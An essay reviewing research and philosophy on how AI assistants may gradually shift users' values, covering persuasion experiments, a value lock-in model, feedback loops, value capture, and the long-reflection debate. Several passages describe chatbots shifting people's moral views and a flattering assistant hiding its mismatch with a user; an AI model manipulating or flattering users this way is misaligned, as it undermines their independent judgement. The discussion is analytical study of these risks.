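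Writing suggestions can shift opinions without any argument. In the 2023 co-writing experiment mentioned earlier, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society. Participants' opinions shifted towards the assistant's side, but they were surveyed straight afterwards, so the experiment couldn't show whether the shift lasted. The language model is also long out of date. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. If that holds up, a label warning of bias on Ruth's assistant wouldn't protect her much.

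### Opinions, values and how people revise them

People can change their opinion of a policy without changing their values. Ruth could turn against rent control because she learned about its effects on housing, and still care as much about tenants. Some of the longer-lasting persuasion is like this. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The participants changed their minds about what had happened in the world, and most observers would be glad they did.

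Two studies from April 2026 are more directly about values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot reasoned from moral rules that people should never break, and the other from whatever would produce the most well-being overall. The researchers gave each person separate scores for how much weight they put on rules and on consequences, since someone can care a great deal about both.

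People who talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to rules afterward, without giving less to consequences. The other chatbot had the opposite effect. Two weeks later the groups still differed, but the gap had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations for rules and from 0.98 to 0.73 for consequences.

This is a large effect on something close to a value. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas as the discussions, so some people may have remembered the answers they reached. Two weeks is also short compared with the months it took for the effects in the British study to fade.

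The experiment by Teng and colleagues was smaller, with 53 participants in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned after two weeks. Participants rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a participant had judged an act harshly and for strictness if they had judged it mildly. Harsh ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and stood at 6.8 two weeks later.

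A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people give them a second time. The scenarios that participants didn't discuss in moral terms make a weak comparison, because their ratings started near the middle and had less room to move. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled out this natural shift as the explanation, but the result needs repeating with more people.

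Both studies measured which judgements people made, but not whether people had become worse at revising them. Teng's participants became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on what the chatbot argued, so they were still open to argument. They may have changed some of their values, but there is no sign of a value-affecting change, which would alter how they form and revise values in general. To look for one, researchers could return to participants after several months of ordinary use, present a good argument against whatever the assistant had favoured, and see whether they still respond as readily as other people do.

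### An assistant that remembers who she was

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of their worry that assistants could hold users back. Its three main quantities are the user's values (V), the assistant's picture of those values (M), and the environment (E), which represents the values that would serve the user best in society as it is now. The full model has 60 dimensions, but each quantity can be pictured as a point on a line from −1 to 1.

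Four things happen at every step:

1. Society changes, so E moves a distance v.
2. The user learns from experience, so V moves a fraction w of the way towards E.
3. The assistant updates its picture of her, so M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V.
4. The assistant influences her, so V also moves a fraction α of the way towards M.

The simulations add influence from friends and some random exploration. The fourth step causes the problem because the assistant builds M from her past behaviour. M therefore lags behind V, so any pull towards M is a pull backwards.

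If society keeps changing at a steady speed, all three points end up moving at that speed, a fixed distance apart. M covers a fraction λ of its gap from V at each step, so to keep up it must trail V by v/λ. The assistant therefore drags the user back by αv/λ at every step. Her own learning has to make up for that and also carry her forward by v, which means that w times her lag must equal v + αv/λ. Rearranging gives:

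lag = (α + λ)/(λ·w) × v

The paper's default settings are λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002.

| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Backward drag at each step | Forward movement her learning must supply | Her lag behind society | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 100 |

An assistant that updates its picture faster causes less lag. With α at 0.4, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.2 to about 0.07. But in this model, any fixed pull above zero adds some lag.

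Tomašev and colleagues call this "value lock-in", which overstates what happens in the simplest case, where society jumps to a new position and stays there. The user eventually reaches that position however strong the pull is, but she needs about 66 steps to close half the gap when α is 0.4, compared with 14 without an assistant. Nobody chose this delay, and it could last indefinitely if society kept jumping before she had caught up.

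### The trust trap

In the model, how much Ruth uses her assistant depends only on how closely M matches V. How far both are from E has no effect, so she may keep using the assistant even when it is out of date.

The gap between M and V is v/λ, which is 0.02 in every row of the table. With the paper's default settings, a gap that small means she relies on the assistant 99.8% of the time, whether she is 20 steps behind society or 100. In this "trust trap", the assistant suits her so well that she has no reason to leave it, and it suits her partly because it has kept her from changing. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch.

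The effect can also spread to institutions. In one extension of the model, the environment moves towards the average person's values, much as laws follow public opinion. When assistants slow changes in people's values, laws also change more slowly, which gives people less reason to change. Suppose the environment moves 5% of the way towards the average person's values at each step (an invented figure). Compared with its speed without this feedback, the environment changes half as fast if assistants exert no pull, a third as fast if α is 0.1, and a sixth as fast if α is 0.4.

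### Are good values the ones that fit?

The model treats lag as a loss because it defines a person's welfare by how closely her values match her surroundings. By this measure, an abolitionist living among Jamaican planters in 1792 would have been better off accepting slavery, and an assistant that kept reminding her of her old convictions would have been harming her.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society may shift in harmful ways, for example by eroding protections for human rights, and that an attachment to past values could then protect people. Their equations show that people anchored to past values change more slowly, but they don't show whether this is bad, because the model leaves out whether the change is for the better.

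Their proposed remedy has the same weakness. They suggest an assistant that pulls its user less strongly toward her old values when she falls out of step with society, and more strongly again once she has caught up. In a country sliding into persecution, that assistant would stop reinforcing her old scruples just when she most needed them. It would also have to measure how far her values were from the ones society currently rewards. They accept that in practice it could only use rough substitutes for this measurement.

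The model also assumes a value for α, so the pull towards people's own past still needs to be measured. The persuasion experiments show chatbots moving people towards positions that researchers chose, not ordinary assistants pulling people back towards their past. Ruth's assistant might pull her back if it kept drafting refusals because she used to refuse, but she could also tell it that she likes the neighbour now, and a good assistant would adjust at once.

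### When chatbots learn from the people they advise

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a chatbot learns from its users while they learn from it. For example, 100 people and one chatbot might try to estimate the share of borrowed cars that come back undamaged. Each person sees a few cases herself and tells the chatbot her conclusion. The chatbot combines everyone's conclusions and reports the result. Each person then treats its answer as new evidence, although part of it is what she told it earlier. She becomes more confident and tells the chatbot so, which makes its answers more confident, and those answers make everyone else more confident too.

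Whether this runs out of control depends on the number of people multiplied by how much the chatbot trusts each person and by how much each person trusts the chatbot. A trust of 0.1 means giving the other's evidence a tenth of its stated weight. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the right answer, but if it is more than 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong one. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction pushes the product above 1.

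"Wrong" here means anything short of exactly right. The loop gives most weight to early observations, so a large group that began with good ones might settle very near the truth. Qiu and colleagues also point out that trust may fall as the group grows, because a poll of five million people can sway someone less than a talk with five friends. Real chatbots have sources besides their users, and people sometimes check facts. For values there may be no right answer, in which case the model describes people growing more confident without learning anything.

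The researchers also simulated 100 agents using a small OpenAI language model. They gave the agents opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether a shrinking population is good for the young. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had formed its view from the agents' opinions. On all four topics, the agents ended up close together near one end of the scale. But they received no new evidence and had no other source to consult, so little in the design could have stopped them from converging.

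Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in the users' own messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster each time ChatGPT is updated with a version that has learned from more recent users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three updates they could study.

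The other results are less consistent. Over the whole period, the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When the heaviest users were tracked individually, all six measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as "partially supporting" their hypothesis and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even "partially supporting" may be slightly too strong, because what people type to a chatbot is a poor guide to what they value. A woman who stops asking ChatGPT about religion, for example, may have found its answers useless and gone back to her priest.

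### Simulated people

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, September 2026) gives a further reason for caution about simulations. The study used answers from the World Values Survey to create about 1,200 simulated people. Language models played these characters, who argued in pairs about topics such as the retirement age, in about six conversations each. Depending on the model, only 2% to 6% of the characters shifted noticeably between their first two conversations and their record as a whole.

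Yet the final spread of values was quite different from the survey's. The share of characters with moderate positions on both of the survey's main scales (traditional to secular values, and concern with survival to self-expression) fell from 20% at the start to between 7% and 13% by the end.

The figures don't show that conversation can distort a whole society while hardly changing anyone in it. More than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. The comparison of the two spreads starts from those assigned values, so it includes that early failure, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Atif and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim their simulation matches how human values change over time. They want researchers to check simulated people against the real population before relying on them.

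This also weakens the evidence from the simulation in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. If language models often can't maintain the moderate views researchers assign them, the agents that finished near the ends of the scale might have done so even without a feedback loop.

### A score for the neighbour

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a change in values that needs neither persuasion nor feedback. A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two old friends. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their fitness trackers showed they had missed the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than their friend.

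He calls this value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she starts basing her decisions on the number instead. Other examples are likes on social media, citation counts and school grades.

The harm can go further than a spoiled holiday. People normally keep adjusting their idea of health or friendship as they learn what suits them, and Nguyen argues that under value capture, whoever designed the measure does this work for them. In related work he describes a further stage, value collapse, in which people lose the ability to notice what the measure leaves out. A clear measure draws attention to whatever it counts. A teacher who watches only grades can overlook a bored pupil who reads astronomy books at night, and so miss the evidence that grades leave something out.

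AI assistants could bring measurable targets into more of life, because software needs a definite goal. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to help her be a better friend. It tracks how often she writes to people and whether she remembers their birthdays, and both figures improve. But it doesn't measure the evening she spent with a friend whose father had just died, when she could think of nothing to say. Organisations face the same risk. A manager may read an unusual job application and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong kind of person. An AI system that screens applications by the firm's existing criteria would have rejected that application before she saw it.

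Of the ways an assistant might influence Ruth, this one best fits the definition of a value-affecting change, because it damages her means of correcting her values. It also has the least experimental support. Nguyen argues mainly from examples, and there are counterexamples, such as the many people who stop using their fitness trackers. A fairly cheap trial could test the idea. Assistants could give half of a group of volunteers a weekly friendship score for six months, and researchers could then ask everyone to describe a good friend. If value collapse is real, the volunteers who received scores should leave out more of what the score doesn't measure, and should still do so some months after the scores stop.

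## Delay when there is no single moment of decision

Suppose that after ten years with her assistant, Ruth has become far more trusting and can't say why. Her sister thinks she should have waited, but it is hard to say when. A cooling-off period follows a request and a reversibility requirement applies to a proposed change, but Ruth never asked for her values to change and nobody proposed it. A moratorium suspends a class of actions, but all she did was send messages. Even a tripwire needs a baseline and something to stop.

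Delaying each step wouldn't help. If every message had to wait three months, the neighbour would have found another car. No single message did any harm, and Ruth read each draft, liked it and chose to send it. Yet together the messages led to an outcome she might have refused if anyone had asked her at the start.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may try them all out. He then returns to his current setting and either stays there or moves up by one for $10,000. He may never move down.

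Each week, one more step brings him extra money and no added pain he can notice, so he takes it. At setting 1000 he has $10 million and would give it all back to return to zero. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that the pain needn't be especially intense at any moment to ruin the man's life, because it never stops.

An obvious reply is that at least one step was a bad trade, even if he didn't feel the harm. If a thousand steps do more harm than $10 million can make up for, the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest a way to detect harm he doesn't notice. The man tries each setting many times and describes the pain each time. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time, and call them "moderately painful" otherwise. The difference is evidence that the higher setting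 hurts more.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this solves the puzzle. The man may care only about how he feels now, and a record of how often he used certain words doesn't change that. They also describe a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. No cigarette is less worth smoking than the one before, so she couldn't use a record to work out where to stop.

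In their own answer, they compare avoiding pain to writing a book. An author could skip any one session and still finish the book, but if she skips every session when she would rather do something else, she will never finish it. Her pattern of choices is then irrational even though no single choice was. Likewise, the self-torturer has to stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, and he may stop at any reasonable setting, even though one more step would earn him more money.

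Other philosophers think he needs a plan. Michael Bratman argues that a man who decides in advance to stop at setting 25 should do so, because if he breaks that resolution he will probably break the next one too. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that someone who planned to stop at 25 and stopped at 26 has done nothing wrong. White objects instead that the man who goes all the way to 1000 has made a mistake even if he never had a plan to break. White proposes judging the man by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start.

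Tenenbaum and Raffman also deny that the puzzle is just a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, although removing enough grains does. If the puzzle were just that, it would give them no good reason to revise the standard theory of rational choice. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their argument on this point fails for the self-torturer and doesn't extend to most other projects with vague goals.

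The disputes are about why he should stop, since hardly anyone thinks he should go on to 1000, but none of the accounts identifies one setting as the right place to stop. In proposals to delay gradual change, any review date or limit on the total change will likewise be somewhat arbitrary. Ruth needs to set a date for reviewing her assistant, even though a critic can always ask why she chose five years instead of six when either would do.

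### The drifter may end content

The self-torturer dislikes pain just as much at setting 1000 as he did at zero, which is why he wants to go back. But Ruth's standards may have changed after ten years, so she may be glad that she trusts people and pity her former self, who wouldn't lend her car.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) concentrates on people who keep some lasting concerns that their choices serve badly. It sets aside anyone who has changed so much that she has no such concerns, and allows that she may inevitably choose inconsistently. Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer also depends on a lasting project. An author who never finishes her book because she keeps reading the newspaper has failed by her own standards. It is much less clear that she has failed if she loses interest in writing and becomes a happy gardener.

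White's approach can still be applied to Ruth by asking what plan would have been reasonable for her before she began. But that judges the new Ruth by the old Ruth's values, which the new Ruth may reject. The comparison with the self-torturer works best for a concern that the old and new Ruth share, such as being able to notice when someone is cheating her. If she loses that ability in a thousand small steps, she has made something like his mistake, but without the pain that lets him recognize it.

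### A railway and some tuna

Ruth's drift involves one person, but many people taking small steps can also remove the alternatives. The economist Alfred Kahn described this in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), using the example of the railway that served Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the train was slow and uncomfortable, but was the only reliable way into town in bad weather. People went by car, bus or plane when they could, so the line didn't earn enough to keep running. It closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers.

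Each traveller had decided only how to make one trip. Nobody had asked them whether trains should run at all, which was what the railway had to decide. Kahn thought they would have pledged more each year to keep the service than they were spending on tickets. His evidence was mainly introspection, so he may have been wrong about the other passengers, but asking for a pledge would at least have given them a choice about whether the service continued.

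Something similar could happen to advice. Suppose people in Ruth's town start asking their assistants about debts and divorces instead of going to the local advice centre. Each assumes the centre will still be there if the assistant turns out to be useless. When it closes, the town loses a source of advice other than the assistants without anyone having chosen this.

People also forget what they have lost. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal, and so measures only the decline since then. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. His example was a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his nets, for which there was no market. By the time Pauly wrote,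 the tuna had almost disappeared from those waters.

A later survey of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California found the same kind of forgetting within living memory. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had once been common.

An old logbook can show a young fisher that grouper used to be more plentiful, and the fisher will probably agree that more would be better. But an old diary may not persuade a young reader that people used to be right about obedience or strangers. She may find its values repellent, sometimes with good reason.

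### A drift too slow for the survey

Suppose researchers survey a population every quarter and combine the answers into an index of values. The index moves 0.02 standard deviations a quarter, always in the same direction, and the survey can detect only differences above 0.1 standard deviations. These figures are invented, and the table ignores chance variation.

| Quarter | Change since last quarter | Change since a year earlier | Change since the start |
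|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 (alarm) |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Researchers will never raise an alarm if they compare each quarter with the previous one or with the same quarter a year earlier, which is Pauly's problem on a shorter timescale. If they use a fixed baseline, they will raise the alarm in the sixth quarter. After ten years, the average score has shifted by 0.8 standard deviations and is higher than about 79% of scores were at the start.

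A bigger survey is a poor substitute for a fixed baseline. Surveying about 770 randomly chosen people each quarter gives a detection threshold of roughly 0.1, but detecting a change of 0.02 between one quarter and the next would take about 19,000 people each time. Researchers should also follow some of the same people throughout, because the index can move when older people die and younger ones replace them, even if nobody changes their mind.

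An alarm shows that values have moved, but not whether they have improved. The survey would have raised its alarm as more Americans came to approve of marriage between black and white people, one of the clearest moral improvements of the twentieth century. According to the polling company Gallup, the share who approved rose from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations in ten years, slightly faster than the drift in the table.

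### Making a moment to decide

If a gradual change never presents a decision, someone has to create one. The simplest way is to schedule a review, but the self-torturer already has one every week and it doesn't protect him, because although he can compare setting 400 with zero, he only has to decide whether to go from 400 to 401. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick suggested letting one step stand for the whole series, as when a dieter treats a second helping as a symbol of overeating in general. A reviewer can do this more directly by asking Ruth whether she accepts the whole change since she began.

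The review also needs a consequence. If the assistant keeps running whatever Ruth answers, or even if she doesn't answer, the review is just another small step. Her subscription could lapse after three years unless she renews it at a meeting with someone the company doesn't pay. The meeting would take time and money, and people may soon treat it as a formality. A review alone also can't show whether Ruth's values have drifted or she has learned something about morality. She has to give reasons, but she may be good at finding reasons for whatever she now believes, and her reviewer may have drifted in the same way.

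If people store a baseline of their answers to questions about their values, they can compare their later answers with it. Old answers are easy to store, though a file of everyone's moral views would tempt governments and advertisers. The meaning of a question can also change. "Would you lend your neighbour your car?" will mean something different when cars drive themselves. A baseline is more useful if people record it early, because after years of using AI assistants their answers may already reflect much of the change.

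**We can sometimes tell drift from learning if we know the reasons for people's old answers, but not from the answers alone.** Suppose Ruth once wrote that she wouldn't lend her neighbour her car because he had dented two others, and she now lends it to him. If he has since become a careful driver, she has learned something. If he has dented a third car, her old reason still applies, and her change of mind may be drift unless she has a new reason for it.

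To find out whether the assistant caused the change, researchers need to compare users with people who have hardly used it. If both groups' values changed equally, the assistant probably isn't responsible. People who choose to avoid the technology make a poor comparison because they already differed from users. A better test would be to introduce a new assistant in randomly chosen towns two years before the others, much as China's staggered introduction of new textbooks let economists isolate the curriculum's effect. The later towns would go without whatever good the assistant does, and people there would still hear its opinions from friends elsewhere.

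A comparison group shows what caused a change, but not whether the change was an improvement. To help find out, researchers could take the facts and arguments that users say changed their minds, check the facts, and present both to people in the later towns. If those people move in the same direction, the users may well have learned something. If they don't, the users' change probably came more from repetition or habit than from reasons. The test isn't conclusive, because a bad argument can persuade both groups and some lessons can only be learned through experience.

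A limit on cumulative change is closest to the plan Bratman recommends. Regulators could require a pause once the index had moved 0.3 standard deviations from its baseline, which takes 15 quarters in the example. Such a pause could do great harm. At the pace Gallup recorded after 1958, Americans' views on interracial marriage would have reached the limit in the fourth year. A government that capped changes in its citizens' opinions would also be more dangerous than most of the drift it prevented.

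The limit makes more sense if it applies to people's ability to reconsider. Regulators could test users with something like the game in which a reliable partner starts to cheat, and require a pause once users had become a set amount worse at noticing the cheating than they were at baseline. Someone changing her mind about marriage would not count toward the limit. But the ability to reconsider is harder to measure than opinion, and companies would argue about whose product had caused a loss that built up over ten years.

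Ruth could also spend a month each year without her assistant. For many people, automatic pension deductions work better than repeatedly resolving to save. The month off could likewise be the default, and she would have to give some notice to cancel it. It would be inconvenient and she might lose some work, especially if her colleagues kept their assistants. Someone who is blind and relies on an assistant to read her post would need an exemption, because a month without it would be far too hard.

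The month would show how far Ruth's outlook depends on daily contact. If she becomes wary again within a fortnight, the assistant was sustaining her new attitude, as the current sustained Mr. B.'s taste in music. That is some evidence of drift but not proof, since a man who stays sober only while he goes to meetings hasn't been deceived by them. If her trust lasts, she may have learned something or formed a lasting habit. She can find out only if she still has somewhere else to go for advice, so the town may have to pay for an advice centre that most people seldom use.

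## Postponing irreversible change for a whole civilisation

A month without an assistant is a small delay for one person. The long reflection that Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose would make all of humanity put off irreversible changes for centuries or longer, while people worked out what is valuable. Ruth might still get her implant in that time if the off switch worked, but a clinic might have to refuse to edit her daughter's genes for as long as either of them lived.

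### Safety first

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then reflects on what would be best, and acts on its conclusions only afterwards. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his description of people who have "room to breathe" and can compare the futures open to them.

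The first stage would be hard to reach. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), a critical essay, reports that Ord puts the risk of extinction this century at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 550 a year. For a 90% chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection, humanity would need to cut the annual risk to about 1 in 95,000.

During the delay, MacAskill wants free speech, migration and political experiments to continue, because he expects people to learn from them. The prohibitions would cover steps that could determine the long-run future, above all spreading to other stars. Ord's examples of such steps also include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt radically new bodies. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell advanced AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

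Proposals for how long to postpone irreversible change differ by a factor of several thousand. The EA Forum's entry on the idea lists most of the proposals in the table below. The last column shows how long each delay would be if humanity's lifespan, assumed to be a billion years, were scaled down to an 80-year life.

| Who proposed it | Length | Share of an 80-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Centuries or more | 13 minutes, for 300 years |
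| Hilary Greaves and colleagues (2019) | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | 21 hours, for 30,000 years |
| Wei Dai (2019) | Thousands or millions of years | 2 hours to 3 months, for 3,000 to 3 million years |
| MacAskill (2018) | 10,000 years in one interview, perhaps a million in another | 7 hours or 29 days |

### The case for taking so long

MacAskill's main argument is that thoughtful people have held terrible moral views with great confidence. Aristotle devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes, and that anyone who settled the galaxy now would take those mistakes with them. In his 2025 essays, he adds that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target (summarised in Brobin, 2026, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*).

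He also thinks the wait is short compared with what it protects. Most people spend more than seven hours choosing a career.

That comparison leaves out the people who would have to wait. Stocker points out that a 10,000-year reflection would require 500 generations to make sacrifices for people further removed from them than the builders of the pyramids are from people today. He borrows an image from the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be pillars supporting a floor for others to dance on. How much these generations would sacrifice depends on what the rules forbid. Few people alive now would mind losing the chance to settle another galaxy, but a ban on genetic enhancement could deprive some of them of large benefits if safe methods existed.

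### Keeping options open

MacAskill has since made the idea less specific. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that although he is a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he suggests aiming for an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one version of this. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but can see that it makes sense to climb to higher ground.

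He rejects designing a utopia, because past visions of utopia now look dreadful. He also thinks that fixing problems one at a time, most urgent first, won't be enough when superintelligence raises many at once. His provisional list of what a society needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of possible futures and debates that better arguments tend to win. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he compared this to the US Constitutional Convention, which settled how Americans would make decisions rather than what they would decide.

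This avoids committing anyone to a million years, but the arrangement still has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, which is one of the conditions on MacAskill's list. In 2022 he called this the lock-in paradox, because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. The convention is also a mixed precedent, because its delegates barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred anyone from amending that clause before then.

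### How a pause could become permanent

Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that irreversible change is common and usually comes from many small choices that push the same way. Within a few decades, these choices add up to a change that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it would require a world government.

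Ord opposes a single central power because he fears it could lock in bad values. He prefers the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A period of reflection could fit that preference if the rules forbade only a few conspicuous acts, such as launching ships to other stars, and left ordinary life alone. But values would then keep drifting, perhaps beyond recognition, and nobody would have reflected on most of the change.

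Hanson next objects that people would get used to the regime. Generations raised in a static world of moral debate might come to think it the ideal way to live. A defender can reply that people also get used to growth and competition, and that a variety of societies would let them compare ways of living. But the regime is supposed to be temporary, and people who got used to it might no longer want to end it.

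Finally, if ending the reflection takes a strong consensus, a small group that wants it to continue can prolong it forever. The reflection could instead lapse unless people voted to renew it, but a minority could then end it early by blocking the renewal. People with ships ready to leave might be the keenest to do this.

The length of the reflection matters more for the risk of getting stuck in it than for the value lost to delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting on today's values would produce a future worth 50, a completed reflection would raise that to 60, and a reflection that never ends would be worth roughly 0. Reflecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting stuck is below one in six. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 each year, the cumulative chance passes one in six after about 1,800 years. Ord's few centuries would be safe enough, but over 10,000 years the chance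 would reach 63%.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson argued that any power able to make the whole world reflect on its values could also freeze them, a danger he said MacAskill hadn't considered. Hanson also doubted that expert deliberation had caused much moral change so far.

In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill says he thinks people with total power would probably reflect badly, since they no longer have equals who push back. For a joint project to build superintelligence, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to any single country, because its members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. He admits there is a "huge tension" between opposing concentrated power and designing such a project. If each of five members had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so is only 0.03%, but the chance that at least one would is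 67%. A coalition enforcing a long reflection would therefore be hard for authoritarians to take over, but it would probably have to deal with at least one authoritarian member.

### Thinking without pressure

Larks, a contributor to the EA Forum, argued in 2022 that stagnation might make people worse at thinking. War, trade and engineering have pushed people towards accurate beliefs, because those who misunderstood the world lost battles or customers. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they were enjoyable or because believers shamed anyone who doubted them. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get ahead only by making others worse off, and they would use moral arguments to do it. Larks mentions Japan, which largely shut out the world for over two centuries and, as far as Larks knew, made no great advance in that time.

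Larks accepts that the proposal might not ban growth, but growth would have to slow almost to nothing if people stayed in one solar system for long enough. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would end up about 10<sup>86</sup> times larger, and the observable universe contains only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. So a period of reflection that lasted thousands of years would probably be stagnant.

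It is less clear that competition improves anyone's morals. Jamaica's planters understood commerce well, and their profits gave them a reason to defend slavery. Larks's best reply is that practical work trains people to follow arguments and accept unwelcome results, which also helps in moral philosophy. If so, people should reflect while the economy grows. But Larks would also have them colonise space while they reflect. That gives up much of the benefit of reflecting, because nobody could call back settlers who left with the wrong values.

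### Can safety come first?

Stocker doubts that anyone could follow Ord's stages in order. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is the sort of decision Ord wants people to reflect on first. MacAskill has suggested that the people who reflect might have enhanced their intelligence, but whether to enhance human beings is another of the questions to reflect on. The EA Forum's entry concludes that safety conflicts with keeping options open throughout, so it may make little sense to treat them as separate stages. MacAskill's newer account fits this better because it lists both as conditions to pursue together, though it doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other.

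The people reflecting might also excuse a wrong because their society depends on it, as Aristotle may have done when he defended slavery. Stocker asks whether philosophers in a future society that became safe by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs would be any more willing to condemn that.

Stocker also suspects there is no single answer. Following Isaiah Berlin, he argues that good ways of life can conflict, as the classical and Christian ideals have for two thousand years. MacAskill has allowed for this by suggesting that different parts of civilisation could pursue different visions. But people could discover that they need such a compromise without debating for 10,000 years, so Stocker's point still counts against the longest proposed delays.

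The best counter-argument Stocker finds is that the reflection might be quick. By his figures, all the thinking humans have ever done comes to about 10<sup>36</sup> operations, and a planet-sized computer could do 10<sup>42</sup> per second. If more computation is all philosophy needs, people could have the answers within days. He replies that people might set themselves on a disastrous path while building the computer.

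Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought (2026), gives another reason for doubt. He thinks AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". He expects that after thousands of years of reflection, his future self would seem alien to him and want worlds he neither understood nor cared about. An AI could report that self's conclusions in an afternoon, but he would still have his present values and would have to live in the world his future self chose. He doesn't find it obvious that he should defer to that self. Ruth faces the same difficulty when her wary and trusting selves disagree.

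### Those who don't wait

People may be unable to wait even if they would all prefer to. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, imagines enhancements that improve as quickly as phones but that nobody can update later, such as edits to embryos or implants that work only in a young brain. Each year's children outperform those born the year before. The period when a person is at her peak relative to others, now perhaps 20 or 30 years, shrinks to two or three in her early twenties. Refusing to enhance a child puts her at a further disadvantage, so parents join what Sparrow calls an "enhanced rat race" even if they would rather live in a world where enhancement was impossible.

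Moral enhancement might not remove competitive pressure. Sparrow argues that unless nearly everyone had it, those who did could lose out to those who didn't, which gives each person a reason to decline it. A society that spent its time reflecting while its neighbour built an army would have a similar problem.

He wants governments to consider banning some enhancements, refusing to fund the research, or restricting what licensed surgeons and pharmacists may provide. He rejects the claim that nobody can stop a useful technology, pointing out that societies have often declined to develop things they knew how to make. But his remedies rely on a government that can enforce them on its own citizens. Rival states have no such authority above them, so an agreement between them would hold only if each preferred keeping it to breaking it.

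The parties would need to define the forbidden acts, detect them, ensure that cheaters lose more than they gain, and decide when the agreement ends. Inspectors could find rocket launches and large data centres far more easily than edited embryos. Late detection also matters more for some acts than for others. If inspectors discover a secret AI training run after three months, other developers can resume their own, but a starship that left three months ago may be beyond anyone's reach.

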